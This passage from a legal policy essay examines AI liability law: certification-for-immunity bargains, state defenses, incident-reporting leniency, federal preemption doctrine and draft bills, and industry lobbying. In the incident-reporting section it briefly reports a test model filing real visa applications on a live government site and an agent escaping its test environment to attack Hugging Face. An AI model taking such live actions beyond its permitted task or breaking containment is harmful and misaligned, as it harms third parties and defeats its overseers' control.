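Ball anticipated this danger and included safeguards against a "race to the bottom" among certifiers. They can work only if the government notices when a certifier's standards are too low. That takes some of the quick technical judgment that Ball doubted a central regulator could supply, although supervising a few certifiers is easier than writing every standard. A certifier also has less incentive than an insurer to be strict. An insurer that approves a careless developer has to pay for the accidents, whereas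 a certifier would lose money only if the statute made it liable or customers left.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized SB 3444, would instead expand developers' liability. In 2024 he proposed strict liability for harms from advanced AI, with punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe too large to insure. A developer usually knows more about its models than any outsider. If it has to pay for the harm its models cause, it has reason to look for precautions that no certifier has thought of, and to keep looking after it is certified.

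A supporter of certification could reply that lawsuits come after the harm and that courts hesitate to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. Both points are fair, but the second weakens the bargain. If misuse suits seldom succeed, protection from them is worth little, and developers will not accept demanding standards to get it. The protection can motivate developers only to the extent that it takes something valuable from victims. The exchange is worthwhile if certification prevents more harm than the threat of those suits would have.

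The original 2025 version of California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had private organizations approved by the state certify AI models. Certification would have helped protect a developer sued over an injury or property damage.

Legislators can keep the certification in a bill like this and remove the protection from suits. Developers would then have less reason to volunteer for certification, but customers and insurers might still ask for a certificate, and a developer could offer it in a negligence case as evidence of reasonable care. The plaintiff could respond with evidence that the certifier's tests were superficial, and a jury would decide how much weight to give the certificate.

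### State defenses for managing risk

Texas has enacted a defense that mentions recognized risk frameworks, but it protects companies only from the state. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits a short list of harmful practices, such as developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. Most of the other prohibitions on private companies also depend on intent, so a developer whose carelessness let a chatbot encourage a suicidal user to self-harm would probably not violate the chapter.

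The attorney general enforces these rules. A defendant is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It is also not liable if it discovered the violation through feedback, testing or following state guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. The wording of this last option is garbled, but on the most natural reading, a company must have found the violation as well as followed a framework.

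The defense does not require the company to fix what it found. A separate provision encourages fixes by giving a company 60 days after the attorney general's notice to correct a violation. If the company does so, documents the correction and changes its policies, the state cannot sue. Otherwise it faces penalties that are small for a large developer: $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

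The defense applies to "an action under this section", meaning a suit by the attorney general. A family suing for negligence or a defective product would not face it. The chapter also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed a framework, but this presumption covers only the care "required under this chapter", so it does not change what the family has to prove.

One clause might still make the family's case harder. Under it, the chapter "does not provide a basis for" a private right of action for violating the chapter "or any other law". A developer could argue that this stops a plaintiff from using a violation of the chapter to establish negligence. The family could answer that negligence is a judge-made claim that needs no right of action from the legislature. The family has the better argument, since the clause does not mention evidence or negligence, but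 clearer drafting would have avoided the dispute.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, covered discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Its affirmative defense set a harder test, because a company had to discover a violation, cure it and also comply with a recognized framework such as NIST's. The act expressly limited this defense, and a presumption of reasonable care for companies that performed its duties, to enforcement by the attorney general. In Texas, a court has to infer that limit from the words "an action under this section". Colorado lawmakers postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

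Utah passed a narrower defense in 2025 for suppliers of mental health chatbots. It applies to certain claims if the supplier writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. Filing makes it harder for a company to produce a convenient policy after something goes wrong, but the policy's quality still depends on what the statute requires it to contain and whether anyone at the state agency reads it critically.

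### What the White House offered companies that report incidents

Federal officials have considered a different exchange, in which regulators go easier on a company that reports incidents. Earlier, in October 2026, the White House was threatening developers that stayed silent. That month Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to complete failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm.

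The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

The task force met again behind closed doors on November 12, and accounts of its recommendations differ. According to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The official said the old thresholds for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information.

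Companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks would get at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An administration spokesperson also distinguished AI developers from operators of critical infrastructure, telling Reuters that the task force had discussed reporting standards for developers and how banks, energy firms and other operators could come forward without fear of legal consequences (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

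A bank attacked by an AI agent is a victim, while the company that built the agent may be at fault. Forgiving the bank's outdated security could bring useful warnings with only a modest downside, but forgiving the developer would weaken the penalty for letting the agent escape. The spokesperson's statement and the think tank's summary both support the narrower reading. The claim that developers would benefit too comes mainly from the unnamed official.

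Either way, the recommendation concerned action by regulators. An agency that holds back its own enforcement does not cancel anyone's right to sue, so people injured in an incident would keep their tort claims. The leniency had not become binding either. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) noted that Reuters had described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or new legal protection.

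Legislators have good reason to reward prompt reports. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reported that developers then disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But a developer that fears private suits may stay silent even if regulators promise leniency, because a plaintiff could try to obtain its report and use it in court.

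The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a more limited model. It protects companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats. A company that warns others about an attack can still be liable for the carelessness that let the attackers in. The act is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

### Using a violation of a safety law in a negligence case

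California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 impose safety duties on the largest developers without giving them immunity in return. All three deny injured people a private right of action. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

Ordinary negligence claims survive that denial, but the three states have different rules on how much a violation of the statute would help a plaintiff.

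California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the injury. The statute must also have been designed to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

New York is stricter with defendants. In *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 case about a buggy traveling at night without the lights required by statute, the state's highest court held that an unexcused violation was negligence in itself, which the jury could not forgive. The violation still had to contribute to the accident, since missing lights would not matter if the other driver had seen the buggy anyway. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence, but the defendant can rebut it by showing it acted reasonably.

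Developers will probably argue that a plaintiff who relies on a violation is evading the legislature's decision to deny a private right of action. Some courts have accepted that argument under other statutes. California plaintiffs have a good reply, because the presumption only helps them prove a negligence claim they already have.

The purpose of the statute may be a bigger obstacle. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Raines would struggle to show that the legislature designed the law's duties to prevent one boy's suicide, although the survivors of a mass poisoning would have a much better argument.

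Plaintiffs would still have to connect the violation to their injuries. A developer that publishes its safety framework a month late has broken the law, but the delay is unlikely to have caused anyone's injury. SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and this is the violation most likely to help a plaintiff. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test for chemical weapons risks for four weeks, but stop after three days. If the remaining tests would probably have exposed the flaw that a poisoner used, the violation is closely tied to the harm.

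Because the developer writes the framework, it can reduce this exposure by promising only three days. Unlike under SB 3444, plaintiffs could still argue that three days was unreasonably short, because complying with a statute does not normally prove that a company took reasonable care.

Incident reports may be less useful to plaintiffs, because developers do not have to report every serious failure. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In such a case, a company harmed by an escaped agent could not cite the lack of a report as a violation, but it could still sue the developer for negligence and demand the records of the escape in discovery.

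## Can federal preemption shield developers?

The RISE Act would explicitly grant developers immunity, but Congress could also end state tort claims by preempting them. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, including the negligence and product liability rules that state judges have developed. If Congress set a national safety standard for AI models and barred states from adding requirements, a developer sued by an injured person would argue that a verdict against it would impose an additional requirement.

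Preemption is express when a federal statute contains a clause that displaces state law, and courts then decide how far the clause reaches. Preemption can also be implied, even from a statute that never mentions state law, if a company cannot obey both federal and state law or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. It is also implied when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, which happens occasionally.

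### Why a ban on state "requirements" can reach a jury's verdict

Many federal safety statutes forbid states from imposing "requirements" that differ from the federal ones. That word may cover jury verdicts as well as state regulations, because a verdict can also force a company to change its product. If juries keep awarding damages to people whose pacemakers lacked a certain part, the manufacturer must add the part or go on paying.

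The Supreme Court has applied this idea to medical devices with opposite results. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued over a pacemaker that failed and left her needing emergency surgery. Medtronic had brought it to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The agency spent about 20 hours on a typical review of this kind, compared with 1,200 for a full approval. The Court let Lohr's suit continue because the FDA had not required a particular design that her claims could contradict. But five of the nine justices agreed that a tort duty could count as a state requirement.

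Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its catheters burst in his coronary artery. The FDA had given the device full approval, and Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel could not use state law to challenge what the FDA had approved. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may undervalue the benefits of a risky design.

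Federal law gave Riegel no claim to replace the state claims he lost. A patient can still sue if a manufacturer violated the FDA's own requirements, because a state duty that matches a federal one adds no new requirement. But a device can injure someone even when the manufacturer has followed the approved design exactly.

The Court extended this reasoning to pesticides in June 2026. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's maker, Monsanto, had not warned of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved a label without a cancer warning, which Monsanto had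 to use.

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven Supreme Court justices held that federal pesticide law barred Durnell's failure-to-warn claim. The law forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the claim would have required a warning that the EPA did not require. Durnell argued that Missouri and federal law required the same thing, an adequate warning. The majority held that this comparison was made at "far too high a level of generality", because the EPA had decided specifically which warnings were adequate.

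Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the relevant federal requirement was the statute's ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri's rule matched it. The statute also provides that registering a pesticide is no defense to a violation. The majority answered that this provision concerns the EPA's enforcement and does not apply to tort suits.

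Durnell also warned that an agency may be slow to react to new evidence. The EPA must formally review a pesticide every 15 years, but it can act sooner. Manufacturers must also report new evidence of harm, and anyone can petition for a change. The Supreme Court considered these safeguards sufficient. They would be less reassuring for AI models, because developers may replace a model several times before an agency finishes one review.

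The *Durnell* decision probably ends the main claim in thousands of Roundup cases, but the preemption clause for pesticides covers only labeling and packaging. Under *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), a plaintiff can still claim that a pesticide was defectively designed. The law firm Dechert notes that the *Durnell* majority pointed to similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. No federal agency approves AI models or their warnings, so AI developers have no such approval to rely on, though a new statute could create one.

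### When a savings clause fails

Congress can add a savings clause to preserve tort claims, but courts may read it narrowly. In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord and sued Honda because the car had no airbag. Federal auto safety law had a savings clause under which complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. Her claim therefore seemed to be preserved.

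The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff, 5–4, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). It agreed that the savings clause kept the statute's express preemption clause from reaching tort claims, but held that implied preemption still barred her suit. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints while they phased in new ones, and a tort duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan.

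Two years later, in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine*, the Court ruled unanimously for a man whose wife had fallen from a motorboat and been killed by its propeller. He claimed that the motor should have had a propeller guard. Federal boating law displaced any differing state "law or regulation" on boat safety, and the Court read those words to mean statutes and regulations, not common law. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards and decided against it, but unlike the restraint rule in *Geier*, that decision did not reflect a policy of leaving manufacturers free to omit them.

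Preemption also depends on whether federal law left the company free to make its product safer. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the FDA's approval of its warnings preempted her suit. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let her keep her award because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval. The Court also inferred that Congress expected state suits to continue, because it had never given injured patients a federal remedy.

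An AI developer that can retrain or restrict its model whenever it likes is in much the same position as Wyeth, and could hardly claim that federal law prevented it from adding a safeguard. If an agency had to approve every significant change, the developer would have a much better argument, based on *Riegel* and *Durnell*. Strict federal oversight could therefore make preemption more likely unless Congress clearly preserved tort claims.

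The worst result for injured people would be a federal law that removes their state claims and gives them nothing in return. Parents in the Raines' position could then prove that a company had been careless and still recover no damages.

### What federal AI proposals would do to a negligence claim

The federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in how much state law they would displace. In the table, an "ordinary negligence claim" is one that holds an AI developer to the same standard of reasonable care as anyone else.

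| Proposal | Would an ordinary negligence claim survive? | Would people injured by AI gain a federal claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Uncertain | No |
| Executive order (December 2025) | Yes | No |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Yes, but perhaps not when someone else broke the law | No |
| Trump America AI Act (March 2026 draft) | Yes | Yes, for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty |
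| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Yes against developers, but not against licensed auditors after a catastrophe | Only against auditors, for willful misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Yes | No |

House Republicans included a moratorium in their 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or related systems. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper by the moratorium's opponents posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, quotes the text.

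A plaintiff could have cited *Sprietsma* to argue that "law or regulation" did not include negligence, but the moratorium's savings provisions undermined that argument. They listed "civil liability" among the burdens that a state could impose only under certain conditions, which implies that the ban otherwise covered it. A state could impose liability under a generally applicable law, but only if it did so "in the same manner" for AI systems as for non-AI systems "that provide comparable functions".

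Opponents argued in their paper that this condition saved nothing from preemption, because AI usually replaces a person, not another machine. A family suing over a chatbot might have struggled to name a comparable system without AI. But negligence law applies the same standard to nearly every product, and a court reluctant to abolish tort law could have found that enough to meet the condition. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) described the moratorium as preempting only laws that were not generally applicable, and under that reading negligence claims would have survived.

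Another problem was that the moratorium joined its four savings provisions with "and". Read literally, it would have saved a state law only if the law met all four descriptions, including that its primary purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it. No negligence rule has that purpose. A court would probably have rejected such an odd result, but the victim would have had to spend time and money arguing about it. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

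That November, President Trump returned to the idea, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In December he signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft legislation that would preempt them. The draft legislation was not to preempt certain state laws, including those on child safety.

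An executive order cannot abolish a negligence claim, because a president has no general power to displace state law. An agency could do so by regulation only if Congress had given it the authority.

The resulting legislative framework, which the White House published on March 20, 2026, recommended that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). States could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. That would preserve most negligence claims.

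However, the framework also recommended that states not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. "Penalize" might cover only fines and other punishments, in which case a victim could still recover compensation, though perhaps not punitive damages.

Others read the recommendation more broadly. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes it as covering developers' liability for such conduct. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* calls it "something like a liability shield" and compares it with Section 230. According to Digital Health Insights, the framework also warned against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, which suggests that the White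 House was concerned about private suits as well as fines.

On the broader reading, the woman suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting could lose her claim because the gunman broke the law. She would reply that she is suing over OpenAI's own carelessness, and that negligence is a generally applicable rule. But courts often let a specific provision override a general one. The Garcia and Raine suits would be safer, since neither depends on a third party's crime. A terrorist attack using an AI-designed pathogen would always involve such a crime, so the provision could protect developers in some of the worst disasters.

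Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that takes nearly the opposite approach to liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) quotes the bill's savings clause, under which the bill would not preempt any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law". The clause protects negligence claims more clearly than any other proposal does.

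The draft would also create federal claims against developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the plaintiff would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable, and Section 230 would expire two years after enactment.

Some parts of the draft would supersede state law that "conflicts with" them, so a developer might try the argument that worked in *Geier*. It would have a harder time than Honda did, because the clause in *Geier* provided only that complying with a federal standard did not exempt a company from liability, whereas Blackburn's clause addresses preemption directly and names common law.

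### The Great American AI Act and its successor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). The draft defines a model's development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it, and would not affect laws of "general applicability".

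A negligence claim would therefore survive, even if the plaintiff blamed something the developer did before release, such as skipping a test. A state statute that made only AI developers strictly liable would be more likely to be preempted. The developer could argue that the statute specifically regulates development because it imposes liability for training decisions. The draft would leave existing negligence law in place but could stop states from adapting it to AI.

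Samp and colleagues conclude that the draft could also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. If it did, plaintiffs could no longer use violations of those statutes to help prove negligence. They might use violations of the new federal duties instead. But the draft would exempt audit reports and supporting materials sent to the government from freedom of information requests, so a plaintiff might not know until discovery that an auditor had found a problem.

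The draft would, however, give auditors immunity. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a licensed auditor would be immune from "all claims for loss" when a catastrophic risk materialized from a model it had audited.

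The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases, and would get no discovery until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. An auditor that followed the government's recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The drafters followed a public health emergency statute so closely that one passage still refers to the "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

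Suppose an auditor carelessly approved a developer's safeguards and the model then helped someone poison 200 people. The survivors could sue the developer but not the auditor. If their losses came to $2 billion and the developer could pay only $500 million, they could not seek the rest from anyone else in the audit process. The auditor's immunity might attract more auditors, since few firms could afford to insure against such a disaster. But it would remove one of their reasons to be careful, leaving mainly the threat of penalties or a lost license.

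Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. It would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules on how people deploy and use AI. The summary mentions no immunity for auditors.

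Negligence claims would survive this bill too, though developers could still argue that some are preempted. A victim might claim that any reasonable developer would have hired an outside auditor before release. The developer could respond that a verdict on that ground would impose a state auditing obligation. The exception for generally applicable laws is a good answer to express preemption, but *Geier* shows why it may not defeat implied preemption.

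The developer's implied preemption argument would probably fail under the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but nobody would have to approve a model in advance. Like Lohr's pacemaker, a model could be on the market without the government having found it safe. Auditors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate, but the developer could always add more.

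### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains a model once and offers it in every state. If two states demand different tests or safeguards, the developer may have to follow the stricter rule everywhere, so legislators in one state can set policy for people who never voted for them. In *Durnell*, the Supreme Court recognized a similar interest in uniformity, observing that selling a product nationwide with one label can help maintain an efficient market. Digital Health Insights reported that state legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025 and that at least 18 states enacted substantive AI laws.

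A national rule can also protect more people. Obernolte and Trahan argued that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". Someone in a state with no frontier AI law would benefit from federal audits and incident reports. Federal agencies also have classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that a state regulator is unlikely to obtain.

These are good reasons to have one set of rules for testing, reporting and audits, but weaker reasons to displace negligence law. Carmakers sell the same models in all fifty states despite differences in tort law, and every state's negligence law rests on reasonable care. One jury may still condemn a design that another would accept. If that became a serious problem, Congress could replace the state claims with a federal one, using the AI LEAD Act or Blackburn's draft as a model. That would give developers a uniform rule and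 still let injured people sue.

Congress has options besides passing the Great American AI Act or doing nothing. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

### Where Congress stands

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in August, listed only one AI bill as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual images published without consent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still in committee in September.

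Preemption has opponents in both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. The Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had resisted an earlier push, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the July revisions but still criticized the bill's preemption of state safeguards. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a preemption law would almost certainly require support from both parties.

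*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would override state AI laws. It would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

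A federal duty of care would compensate injured people, as negligence law does, only if the bill let them sue. The power to block releases could also strengthen a developer's defense. If federal experts had tested a model and allowed its release, the developer would compare their decision to the FDA's approval in *Riegel*. The senators could prevent that by stating in the bill that government review neither displaces tort claims nor proves that a developer took reasonable care.

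According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority is unlikely to accept a bare moratorium, but it may trade preemption for federal safety duties, since Trahan and Klobuchar have already been negotiating on those terms. President Trump would have to sign any deal, or Congress would have to override his veto.

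## Do developers shape these bills, and is that capture?

Developers try to influence AI law. OpenAI testified for SB 3444, and Anthropic asked California to rewrite a safety bill in 2024. It is much harder to show that a particular clause exists because a company wanted it, since most of the conversations that would prove it are private.

### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), tried to learn about those conversations from people close to them. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, mostly with American congressional staff, academics, and staff at think tanks and advocacy groups. They contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and picked those that mattered most in AI.

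Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. A company might warn lawmakers that regulation would give China the lead, or publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators later copy into law. Experts named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and donations in only four.

Google's 2026 governance plan, described in Tech Policy Press, is a recent example of agenda-setting. It proposes a new regulator for exceptional dangers from frontier models and leaves more familiar harms largely to existing law. This may draw attention away from everyday injuries, but it would not block suits over them, because existing law includes negligence.

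Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to keep out competitors. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. But in early 2024 there was little such policy to capture, and the interviews predate every AI bill described above. The counts also measure how many experts mentioned a method, not how much it changed any law. The interviewees proposed 14 goals for AI regulation, so they might not have agreed on whether a given law served the public.

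Later papers warn more strongly about capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and lawmakers need those companies' expertise. The R Street Institute worries that safety campaigners will persuade lawmakers to regulate and that established companies will then shape the rules to disadvantage their rivals. These are reasons to expect capture, but a critic of a particular bill still has to show that it happened with that bill.

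### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists, by Issue One's count of federal filings. Spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a total of about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

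These totals cover everything the companies lobby about. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Federal filings list the issues but not the amount spent on each, so they don't show how much a company spent on liability.

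AI companies, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center campaigns for limits on such spending. Much of the money went to two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

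*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

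The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future helped defeat a prominent supporter of AI regulation, but the winner was not an opponent of it.

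*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election spending can affect legislation even when the candidate loses. Sledge traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC that rewarded allies in both parties and punished opponents. A state legislator who watched the attack on Bores might decide not to sponsor a liability bill, and no one outside the legislator's office would know.

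### How California's SB 1047 shrank

The changes to California's SB 1047 are better documented publicly. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An early version would have required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe enough. The attorney general could have sued over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe happened. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

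In a July 2024 letter to legislators about the bill, Anthropic said that company safety frameworks like its own were effective and a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million training a model. It objected that detailed guidance from the new division, backed by enforcement before any harm occurred, would be too inflexible for a young technology, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

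In August, Wiener dropped the division and the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe, KQED reported. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that he also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, and required developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted, because another state agency could still set binding requirements for auditors.

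This comes closer to meeting the test of capture than most cases do. Anthropic asked for specific changes, and the sponsor made several of them and named the company among his advisers. But he also credited safety groups, academics and startups, so Anthropic may have been only one of many that wanted the same thing.

It is also unclear whether the changes hurt the public. Brookings concluded that the new standard of care probably meant less rigor and more legal certainty. The standard still demanded as much as negligence law does. The loss of early lawsuits was a bigger concession, because the state would generally have had to wait for harm or an imminent threat, even if the attorney general had learned that a developer was not testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. Supporters of the change could answer that nobody yet knew how to measure these risks, and that a court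 might have punished a sensible company for choosing the wrong test. A critic would have to show that the original bill would have done more good, even after accounting for the chance that it would never have passed. The amended bill passed the Senate 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would threaten growth and slow innovation, according to ITPro's *California’s AI bill is dead in the water*. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, who owned a competing developer, supported the bill.

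Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill covered large models however people used them, while smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest developers but asks less of them. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the message implied, though it does not show that any company changed his mind. The veto also gave developers no protection from suits, because Californians kept the tort claims they already had.

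### OpenAI's letter about SB 53

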